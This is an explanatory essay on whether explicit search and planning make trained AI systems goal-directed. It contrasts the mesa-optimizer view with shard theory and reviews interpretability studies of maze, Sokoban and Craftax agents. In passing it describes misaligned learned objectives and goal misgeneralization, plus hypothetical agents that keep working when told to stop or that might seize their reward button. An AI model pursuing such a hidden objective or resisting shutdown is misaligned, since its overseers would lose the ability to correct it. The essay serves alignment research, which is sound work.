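# Whether Explicit Search and Planning Make Trained AI Systems More Target-Like

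## Two accounts of what training produces, and four tests

A computer can choose a chess move in two ways. A neural network can take in the position, pass it once through its layers and output a move, much as a strong player sees a sensible move at a glance. Or a program can list the legal moves, follow thousands of possible continuations several moves deep, score the resulting positions, and play the move that guarantees the best score however the opponent replies. The two methods may choose the same move in most positions, but their internal workings have little in common. A long dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, concerns this difference.

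Many alignment researchers describe training as aiming a system at a goal, with the danger that developers miss. Critics, chiefly Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, answer that training produces many habits, each active in circumstances like those where it was reinforced, and nothing that should be called a target. They developed this criticism for systems that resemble the at-a-glance network. Many current systems search, plan, or run in a loop around a written goal, and it is unclear how much of the criticism applies to them.

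### The parts of a chess player

The at-a-glance network is a *policy*, a learned mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Reinforcement learning is one common way to produce a policy. The network plays many games, and the training procedure uses a number called the *reward*, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, to make some behaviours more likely and others less likely. Training can also produce a *value function*, or critic, which is a learned estimate of the reward that will follow from a situation. For a chess position, it might output 0.7, meaning roughly a 70 per cent chance of winning.

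The other program adds *search*, also called planning. While running, it generates candidate moves, predicts or tests their results, and chooses among them by a score. The *objective* is whatever the search scores candidates by, and the *evaluator*, or grader, is the component that computes the score. No chess program can follow every line to the end of the game, so Claude Shannon's design, as Stanford explains it, relies on an evaluation function that reduces a position to a single number. The number is higher when the player has more pieces than the opponent, and enormous when the opponent's king is in checkmate. The search's objective is this number, which is only a stand-in for winning. A program that counts pieces will rate a lost position highly as long as it still has its pieces.

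An engineer can write the evaluation function by hand or use a learned value function instead. With a learned function, a network that began as a summary of past reward now guides the search, which makes it hard to say whether the result is a habit or a goal.

Reinforcement learning can be *model-free* or *model-based*. A model-based method trains with an explicit component that predicts the results of actions, and a model-free method trains without one. In chess, that component can be the rules, which give the exact position after every move, or a network that has learned to predict it. These labels describe only how a system is trained. Developers can train a policy with a model and then run the policy alone at *inference time*, when people use the finished system.

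### Training as aiming

The *aiming frame* is the view that training or design points an AI system at a goal, so that alignment consists of choosing the goal and hitting it. Its best-known statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky counts "deep technical obstacles to aiming smarter-than-human AGIs at the right goals" among the sources of danger. The phrase draws on orthogonality, the idea that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal because reasoning about means works the same way whatever the end. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used the same picture in a Google talk reproduced in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, saying that researchers need to learn how to point advanced AI in useful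 directions.

Soares's illustration is Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose Mickey does it with a computer program. Mickey first writes an objective,

$$\mathcal{U}_{broom}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the cauldron is full}\\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty}\end{cases}$$

and then a routine that looks through the available actions $a \in A$, predicts how high each would score, and puts out one that scores well:

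$$\underset{a\in A}{\text{sorta-argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{U}_{broom}\mid a\right]$$

The "sorta" is there because no real program can examine every action in the time available. This program works like the chess program, with buckets in place of chess pieces. One line of code specifies the goal, and the rest of the program would work just as well for a different goal.

Nobody writes that line into a trained neural network, and proponents of the aiming frame know it. Yudkowsky states that training hard on an exact loss function (the quantity that training pushes down) does not create an internal copy of it that the AI goes on pursuing in new environments. His evidence is that natural selection optimized humans for reproductive fitness and produced people who use contraception. He adds that developers have no general method for putting a particular inner property into a system, or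 for checking that it is there. So he sees training as a bad attempt at aiming. Proponents still picture a target because they expect a sufficiently capable system to end up with *some* goal. They argue that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, while nothing corrects a goal that happens to agree with the loss on the cases tested. Competence should then carry over to new situations better than the intended aim does.

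In *The Road to Wanting*, an essay on the site of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how training could gradually produce goals. A thermostat keeps a house within a temperature range without predicting or searching for anything. A driver who has memorized a list of turns can get from one place to another, but one who has learned the street map can also plan routes between places they have never visited. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each small step from the list towards the map is useful in itself, and that behaviour becomes more "wantlike" along the way. By wanting they mean reliably steering towards certain outcomes despite obstacles, with or without feelings, as the book's *Resources for Chapter 3* explains. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, likewise compares an AI's aims to those of a chess program, which makes choices and plans that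 lead to checkmate but has no human-like motives.

The driver example explains well why planning is useful, but less well why a planner should have one fixed destination. Someone with a street map may drive to the office on Monday and the beach on Saturday, and we can't infer from the map's usefulness which destination, if either, is the driver's purpose.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a stricter account, which defines an *optimizer* by its internal structure. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. Behaviour alone is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but its designer did all the searching. By this standard the chess program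 is an optimizer, while an ordinary policy network is, as far as anyone can tell by default, a product of optimization like the bottle cap.

Training may, however, find a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. They call the criterion that training uses the base objective and the criterion that the network's internal search uses the mesa-objective. If the network plans perfectly for its own objective, the relation between the two is

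$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left(O_{base}(\pi_\theta)\right),\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left(O_{mesa}(\pi\mid\theta)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the resulting policy. Training selects $\theta$ by how well the policy scores on $O_{base}$. It never looks at $O_{mesa}$. Any inner objective that yields the same behaviour on the training data is, as far as this procedure goes, equally good.

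They also offer a toy model of when inner search should appear. Let an environment contain $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget of optimization power $P$, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. It can spend $f(x)$ of the budget on making the network able to do $x$ bits of searching for itself, and the remainder on tuning habits, which it must spread over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

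$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Adding one more bit of search means giving up $f'(x)/N$ bits of tuned habit. If that amount rises steadily with $x$, adding search helps until $f'(x)$ reaches $N$, so training favours search in varied environments and habit in narrow ones. Hubinger and colleagues say the simplifying assumptions are questionable, but the model fits chess, where nobody can prepare a response to every position in advance.

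Developers can write a search themselves instead of waiting for one to emerge, and let training supply only the objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this hard-coded optimization, and the standard case is tree search in Go, chess and shogi. Developers can then specify the objective or train it directly, which removes some of the ways it can go wrong. A learned objective is still underdetermined outside the situations it was trained on.

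All of this rests on the assumption that search gives a system enough structure that we can expect it to have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote. They thought it reasonable, but were unsure both whether search is necessary for coherence and whether it is sufficient.

### Training as the growth of habits

Pope and Turner started with human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, which summarizes their 2022 essay, describes a person's values as influences on decisions that past reinforcement formed and particular contexts activate. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher.) For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds. Credit assignment, the process that identifies which earlier thoughts and decisions led to the reward, then strengthens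 "tell a joke" and "decide to hang out". The result is a friendship *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is around and is otherwise mostly inactive. The *shard-style account* is the view that a trained system's values are a collection of such shards, formed by its history of reinforcement.

The account also covers machines. LessWrong's user-maintained page *Shard Theory* describes a research program on how training conditions relate to the values that reinforcement-learning agents acquire, and David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), extends its predictions to both trained models and humans. Others have since summarized the program in nine theses, some much bolder than the rest. In every version, shards can be sophisticated, and several in a large network may be active at once and favor different plans. Pope and Turner describe this as a kind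 of bidding. A child's juice shard, once active, raises the chance of plans that the child expects to lead to juice, while other shards push for other plans. So a shard-style system can plan, but it has no single fixed score for judging every plan.

Much of this depends on a claim Turner had already published in July 2022, that reward is not the optimization target. In Turner's example, you eat a bite of pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "I've just ordered at a till, so I should take out my wallet". These thoughts are about shops, wallets and pizza, not reward, and they become more likely to come up next time. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably picks reward without pizza over pizza without reward, and sees no reason why this process should usually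 produce one.

In the machine version, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, presumably things like "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Suppose the robot becomes clever enough to work out that the button causes these updates. Turner argues that it would still have no reason to seize the button, because its decisions come from trash-related computations and pressing the button gets no trash into the bin. It might even avoid the button, if it can predict that pressing it would make the robot stop bothering with trash. On this view, reward is a reinforcement schedule, a record of which behaviour the trainer strengthened and when. We cannot infer from it alone what the trained system will value, and it does not measure how good outcomes are.

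Turner rejects the argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness and did not produce fitness maximizers. Training also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red thing in a maze, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Yudkowsky draws on the same fact about evolution, and Hubinger and colleagues use much the same maze example. All of them agree that a system need not adopt its reward as its goal. They disagree about whether it acquires some other goal or a bundle of influences that never forms a single goal.

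A better objection is that reward and the intended task almost never coincide exactly. Human raters make mistakes, so a policy that works out what they will approve and does that will score slightly higher than one that simply does the job. This pushes gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to improve its score, towards the first policy. Turner responds that an update can only act on what the network represents. A network that learns to turn right in a maze must represent exits and walls to choose correctly, but it has no comparable need to represent the computer memory that stores the reward. This seems persuasive for a network that starts from random weights, but much less so for a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about raters, rewards and tests before any reinforcement begins. In 2025 Turner added a note conceding that such training may well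 reinforce thoughts about reward, and that whether it does is an empirical matter.

A more basic limit is the essay's scope. In September 2023 Turner marked it as addressing the model-free policy gradient setting, meaning methods such as REINFORCE and PPO that adjust a policy's weights directly so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. Those methods produce the at-a-glance network. Turner expected similar conclusions for model-based methods but did not argue for them at length, and made an exception in a footnote for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible course of action and picks the one with the most expected reward. Turner thought AIXI probably would optimize reward, but that a tree search that consults a neural network about the positions it reaches probably would not. Others have disputed the second judgment in the case of AlphaZero. Turner guessed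 that the key factor is the fraction of the computation that comes from search at run time.

If that guess is right, the two accounts are more like descriptions of opposite ends of a scale than rivals, and we have to look at each architecture to see where it falls.

### Four tests

In this report, a system is *target-like* if it passes the following four tests. Two are about its structure, in the spirit of Hubinger and colleagues, and two are about its behaviour.

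The *location test* asks whether one can point to the component that holds the objective. In the chess program, an engineer can open the evaluation function and read it. The at-a-glance network has no such function to open, because the rule about wins and losses was part of the training code and plays no role once training ends. Failing this test is weak evidence that a network has no objective, because the network might have learned to search internally in a way that nobody has found. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, since researchers could see little inside networks and had no precise general definition of an optimizer. Learned evaluators fall in between, because anyone can point to the file that contains a value function, but nobody can tell from reading it which positions it would overrate.

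Retargeting a system means redirecting it by changing only the component that represents its objective, and the *retargeting test* checks whether competent behaviour follows. If the evaluation function is rewritten to reward moving the king to the far side of the board, the search program will pursue that goal with the same skill at looking ahead. The policy network has no such component to change, so it would have to be retrained on the new game. Soares describes the ideal case as an imaginary box that accepts a description of any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the output extremely large. Real programs tend to fall short of this because many of them use a learned policy to decide which continuations to consider. If that policy keeps proposing moves suited to ordinary chess, the search can only choose among moves that serve the new objective badly. This counts as a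 partial pass, because the objective has changed but some of the competence has not carried over.

More search should bring a system's behaviour closer to its objective, and the *search test* checks whether it does. For example, a chess program could examine ten times as many positions to see whether its results improve by its own measure. A program that counts pieces should win more pieces, whether or not it wins more games. Hubinger and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead an observer. A cleaning robot has the objective of minimizing the total amount of stuff in existence, and it mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up disappears for good. With a better model of the world, it stops cleaning. Its owner thinks it has lost its purpose, even though it has improved by its own objective. If extra search instead leaves a system doing roughly what it would have done without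 it, the shard-style account describes the system better.

The *conflict test* is whether a system still pursues the objective in unfamiliar situations, where habit and objective lead to different actions. In familiar situations they lead to the same action, so observing behavior there can't distinguish them. For example, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, leave it at the entrance and go in to inspect. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back and went in to inspect again, and Fabre reported repeating this some forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp pulled the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares, who retell the story, caution that the quicker wasp may merely have had slightly less rigid reflexes.

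For AI systems the standard illustration is the maze again, in the version of Hubinger and colleagues. During training every door is red, and the agent earns reward for reaching a door:

$$O_{base}=1 \text{ if it reached a door},\qquad O_{alt}=1 \text{ if it reached something red}$$

On the training mazes, both objectives produce the same behaviour. To distinguish them, one can paint the doors blue and scatter other red objects about. An agent that reliably heads for the blue door has kept the rewarded objective. One that skilfully seeks out red objects shows *goal misgeneralization*, meaning it remains competent but pursues something other than what training rewarded. The agent may also just perform badly. Seeking red objects could reflect either a target or a simple habit of walking towards red. To tell which, one would have to block the usual route and see whether the agent finds another.

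### Having a target and having the right one

A system can pass all four tests and still be badly misaligned. Soares's broom passes them and floods the workshop. Its objective is plainly visible, and a different line of code would make it sweep the floor instead. The better it predicts and searches, the more certain a full cauldron becomes, and it keeps going when Mickey tries to stop it. Although a full cauldron earns 1 and never more, the program maximizes the *expected* score, so it always has a reason to fetch another bucket in case there is a leak.

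Hubinger and colleagues divide the possible errors into failures of outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the match between the objective developers train on and what they actually want. Inner alignment is the match between that training objective and whatever objective the trained system's own search uses. The broom's disaster is entirely a failure of outer alignment, because Mickey wrote its objective directly. The maze agent that seeks red objects, supposing it does search, has an inner alignment problem instead. Good planning helps in neither case. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, makes the general point that two minds converge as they get better at prediction, because there is only one world to predict, but may still head for different places as they get better at steering.

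A machine's target can also differ from its builders' target. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion, but Deep Blue searched the tree of chess moves, and promotion was not part of its objective. The four tests are about the machine's objective, and the engineers' hopes matter only for judging whether that objective was a good choice.

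One practical advantage of a target-like system is that a developer who discovers a bad objective knows which part to replace, though not necessarily what to replace it with. Soares sketches the objective Mickey should have written, which subtracts 10 if the workshop floods, adds 0.2 if it's funny, subtracts a million if someone gets killed, and includes "a whole lot more" that nobody has managed to write down.

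## Three networks with no built-in search: a maze solver, a Sokoban player and a Craftax player

Pope and Turner developed the shard-style account for policies that act without any search written by an engineer. Researchers have examined the insides of three such networks for something like a goal. One finds cheese in mazes, one solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and one plays a survival game called Craftax. All three learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a planner or a model of the game, so the shard-style account should fit them if it fits any network. It fits the maze network closely and the Craftax network plausibly. It fits the Sokoban network less easily, because training produced something very like a planner inside it.

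### A mouse trained on cheese in one corner

The maze comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). A mouse sees a picture of the whole maze, moves one square at a time and earns a reward of 10 when it reaches the cheese, which ends the episode. The training mazes varied, but the cheese always sat in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese in random places. The mouse still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. They took the idea from Evan Hubinger, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze to study remedies.

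A network that blundered into walls would also have missed the cheese, so Langosco and colleagues needed a definition that separates incompetence from a wrong goal. They compare two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. Either something pursued a reward function $R$, or a fixed rule $d$ for turning observations into moves produced the path with no aim at all. Averaging over the candidate reward functions and the candidate rules, with prior weights $\eta$, gives

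$$p_{agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{agt}(R),\qquad p_{dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{dev}(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns little reward in the new setting but $p_{agt}$ still exceeds $p_{dev}$ on average over the paths it takes. Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities in a small grid world. A policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a single route and moved at random everywhere else. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

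The definition concerns only behaviour, so a reflex of heading up and to the right could satisfy it. Langosco and colleagues do not claim to have found an optimizer inside the network, and one of their other experiments seems better explained by a reflex. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, which requires keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys already in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This looks more like an attraction to anything shaped like a key than a plan.

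Fairly small changes in training alter the result. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right and ignore coins placed elsewhere. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), but found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level collected coins anywhere in it.

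Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks, each with a slightly larger region around the corner where the cheese could appear than the last. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the 3.5-million-parameter network trained with cheese in a 5×5 region. Turner supervised the project, which helped test the shard-style account he supports.

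In some mazes this network goes to the cheese, in others to the corner, and in a few to neither. Mini and colleagues asked whether they could predict which. Their mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and the corner can split at only one square, the *decision square*. They collected 5,239 mazes with such a square and with the cheese outside the old region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three inputs: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

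An agent with one fixed objective that valued both cheese and corner and disliked walking would also go for the cheese more often when it was near, so the dependence on distance is not by itself evidence for shards. But such an agent should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still predicted the choice after they controlled for steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby activates the cheese-seeking behaviour, as the shard-style account predicts. Their model still mispredicted about one choice in six, so the conditions that activate each tendency are only partly known.

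### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues then looked for the cheese's location in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the picture and choosing a move. About halfway through, the network holds 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. By eye, they found eleven channels that are active where the cheese is. To test whether these channels affect the network's moves, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. The swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, with some other information mixed in.

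They next set a single number in one of these channels, channel 55, to a large positive value at a chosen spot. This is one number out of 32,768, and the mouse often walked to that spot and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked across the maze, they used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a target,

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right)^{1/n}$$

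where $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network makes the $t$-th move of an $n$-step path. With the cheese removed so that it would not compete, the average over all squares of 13×13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are figures per step. At 0.695 a step, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a single deviation less than 3 per cent of the time, though it could wander and still arrive. Targets far from the route to the upper right corner were harder to reach, and putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit. The network evidently has other cheese-seeking machinery that the eleven channels do not include.

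It is also unclear whether any of this changes the network's goal. Channel 55 could record where the cheese is, while some later part of the network makes the mouse approach cheese. Editing the channel would then change only the recorded location, and the mouse would still be seeking cheese. One of Mini and colleagues' results points this way. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted it while the network ran. The mouse sought cheese much less, and often behaved just as if it had not seen any. Adding the vector, however, did not make the mouse seek cheese more, as it should have if the vector controlled how much the network values cheese. With a similar vector for the top right corner, adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

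By its last convolutional layer, the network has turned locations into directions. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, found many channels there that amount to "go up", "go right" and so on. Following them leads to the cheese when it is in the old 5×5 region, but when it is elsewhere, they often point along the path to the top right corner.

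*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up on a related game, comes closer to a choice between goals. It summarizes a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town on a small network that must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. With all the locks removed, the agent could have walked to any of the four objects, yet it still took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94 per cent of the time, and it still moved competently. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52 per cent of the time. The author found these values by trial, mostly on one saved copy of one network. The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark places the agent has yet to visit, and fade as it collects things. Raising every activation would then imitate a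 later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. So the edit seems to skip the network ahead in a routine it had already learned, and it can only reach targets that the routine contains.

### A Sokoban player that learned to plan

In Sokoban, a player on a small walled grid must push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Always pushing the nearest box towards the nearest target fails on many levels, which is why researchers use the game as a benchmark for planning.

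The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. This gives it some time to compute before it acts, but nothing in the design requires it to use that time for planning. Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels when they gave it extra time at the start, which made people suspect that it was planning.

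Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the Sokoban player's memory. They guessed that a planner for this game would keep track of two facts about every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They then trained *linear probes*, very simple classifiers, to predict these facts from a square's 32 memory values. A probe can do well just because the answer is easy to work out from the board, so they also trained probes on the board itself. The probes on the network's memory did far better, so the memory holds information about moves that the player has yet to make.

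When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found that these routes develop tick by tick, several at a time, with some growing forward from a box and others backward from a target until they meet. Occasionally a route has a problem, and the network replaces it with a longer one or assigns the box to a different target. Bush and colleagues compare this process to bidirectional search, a standard method that explores from both ends at once. When they made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network fifteen extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour kept improving.

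To find out whether the routes drive behaviour, they built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. In one set the player could take either path to the boxes. In the other, it could push a box to its target by either route. They made 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to get 200. Left alone, the network took the short way. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

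$$g'_{x,y}\leftarrow g_{x,y}+w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the memory at a square and $w_k$ is the vector for answer $k$. A trial counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. The same test with vectors from untrained probes served as a comparison.

| Layer edited | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
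|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors gave erratic results, with standard deviations of more than 30 points for the player's route, but the gap is wide everywhere except for boxes in the first layer. So the routes are plans in a practical sense, since changing them changes what the network does. But the edits don't change its goal. The player still puts every box on a target, and an edit counted as a success only if it did.

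Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar edits on hard levels, where the player has more ways to go wrong. Editing a box's direction worked 49 per cent of the time on average, and 82.5 per cent of the time when success with any of the three alternative directions counted. The network tended not to make pushes that would get a box stuck, and it usually went back to a better plan once the editing stopped. This is good evidence that the network steers towards a fixed outcome, but these experiments don't show how to give it a different one.

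A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains the mechanism at the level of weights. The network stores its plan directly in particular channels of its memory, where it can be read without a probe. High activation at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The network first activates a few squares next to boxes and targets. Small filters, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the route until a dead end fades and another route can replace it. Channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, and the strongest wins. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the memory of the 59 channels that hold plans, the network's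 success rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they wiped the other 37. They found the same structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

So a network with no planner in its design learned to build candidate routes, drop bad ones and choose among the rest. This rules out the view that a model-free policy is only a collection of reflexes. It does not refute Pope and Turner, who allow shards to plan.

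### Wentworth's proposal and the trouble with heuristics

If training can produce an internal planner, perhaps developers could find it and give it a different goal. John Wentworth proposed this in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calling it "Just Retarget the Search". He assumed that a capable AI would contain a general-purpose search process that takes its goal as an input, and that the AI would have learned concepts that correspond reasonably well to human ones. Developers with very good interpretability tools would locate the search process and a concept such as "what the user intends", then make that concept the search's goal.

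Wentworth's main argument for this is that developers would set the system's objective themselves, which would remove the inner alignment problem completely. They would still have to decide which objective to set. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong choice could be fatal.

Rohin Shah, who also worked on the goal misgeneralization experiments, objected that the assumption about search is probably false. A trained system might consider ten plans, or a million, and most of its skill would then lie in which plans it thinks of in the first place. Shah's example is A*, a classic algorithm for finding routes, which explores whichever point $n$ has the lowest

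$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of getting to $n$ and $h(n)$ is a guess, the heuristic, at the cost of getting from there to the goal. Changing the goal without changing $h$ leaves the algorithm searching in the wrong places.

Wentworth answered that good heuristics can be general. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between two points, ignoring walls, is a usable $h$ for any start and end. A system could generate heuristics like this for whatever goal it received. People seem to do something similar. Wentworth lists tasks that one colleague handled over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

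Another commenter replied with an example from chess. If the engine Stockfish were given the goal of ending up with as many pawns as possible, its specialized rules for spotting winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would become useless. Someone would have to develop replacements, probably through a new round of learning. Shah added that if a network pursues only one goal throughout training, gradient descent is likely to build in shortcuts for that goal.

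The argument narrowed when Wentworth and Shah realized they had different systems in mind. Wentworth imagined a system that calls its search repeatedly on smaller problems, so developers would need to replace only the goal of the outermost call. Shah thought a learned program could plausibly have this structure, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller part. I think this is the right place for the disagreement to end up, because whether a system learns this kind of search depends on what training rewarded. Sokoban rewards the same goal on every level, so the network has no use for a planner that takes other goals.

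### Looking for movable goals in Craftax

Craftax offers a better chance of finding one. It is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers resources, crafts tools, fights monsters and earns reward for a long list of achievements, so it would do well if it could set itself goals such as "get coal" and then "build a bridge". *Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes an attempt to retarget a Craftax player. The player is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million parameters, and it was trained for a billion steps. It receives a symbolic description of the game and has a buffer of past observations.

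The first attempt resembles the Sokoban work. The author trained linear probes to read from the network's activations which goal it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate, because the player's surroundings and inventory are usually enough to tell what to do next. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the player pursue other goals. The author concludes that the network does not seem to represent explicit goals. This is reasonable, but these results alone are weak evidence for it. Bush and colleagues found the Sokoban plans only after guessing which facts a planner would store, and a wrong guess in Craftax would give the same negative result.

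The second attempt changed the network's weights. The author continued training for 50 million steps on a changed reward, such as one for killing cows only, with a strong penalty on changing the weights. The author then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original network. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original network to do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained one. The modified networks hunted cows, made torches or built bridges over water.

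This result is striking, but three things weaken it as evidence for a movable goal. The penalty on weight changes encourages small differences between the networks, so some of the compactness comes from the method. Finding which weights to copy also required retraining the network on each new reward, whereas a retargetable system could be given a new objective directly. Finally, most of the new rewards were for things the player already did in ordinary play, as steps towards its achievements.

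The author considers two explanations. The transplanted weights might belong to a part of the network that evaluates how well each action serves a goal, or they might strengthen habits the network already had, such as those for gathering coal, which the author compares to shards. The evidence is inconclusive, but the author leans towards the second explanation, and so do I, because there was no common set of goal weights that could be redirected to any goal, only separate sets tied to particular goals. The post describes the result as "goal-conditioned reflexes" that are at least partly retargetable, with no sign of long-range reasoning that could be redirected. It also suggests that agents built on language models might be easier to retarget, since their training data covers almost any goal a developer might choose.

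### How the three networks do on the four tests

On the location test, neither the policy nor the critic of the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues studied could be said to hold the agent's objective. The critic rated positions beside the wall at the end of the level highest, with or without a coin in view. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the policy were pursuing what the critic valued, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it walked through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The policy and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The maze network does a little better, since some of its channels track the cheese, but these may hold only a location.

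The Sokoban network comes closest to passing. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any representation of how good each plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not explicitly search. In 2025, they argued that the activations in the path channels themselves represent this. Positive values spread back along a route from targets, negative values spread back from obstacles, and the network follows the strongest route, much as it would if it were choosing with a value function. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer. That claim goes somewhat too far by the strict standard of Hubinger and colleagues. The network does score routes, but the objective "boxes on targets" is spread over the filters that respond to target squares, and no single component represents it.

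Sokoban subtracts 0.1 reward for every step, so a shorter route is better, but the network's path channels do not represent length. The network usually picks the shorter route because it extends all routes at the same speed, so the shorter one connects first. In the same paper, Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both routes drawn in except for the last two squares. The network chose the longer route. This is a small failure of the conflict test, where habit ("take what connects first") and objective ("waste no steps") favor different actions. The mouse fails more seriously, since in many mazes it goes to the corner instead of the cheese it was trained to reach. The Craftax experiments changed the weights and the reward but did not set habit against objective in a new situation, so they don't show whether that network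 would pass the test.

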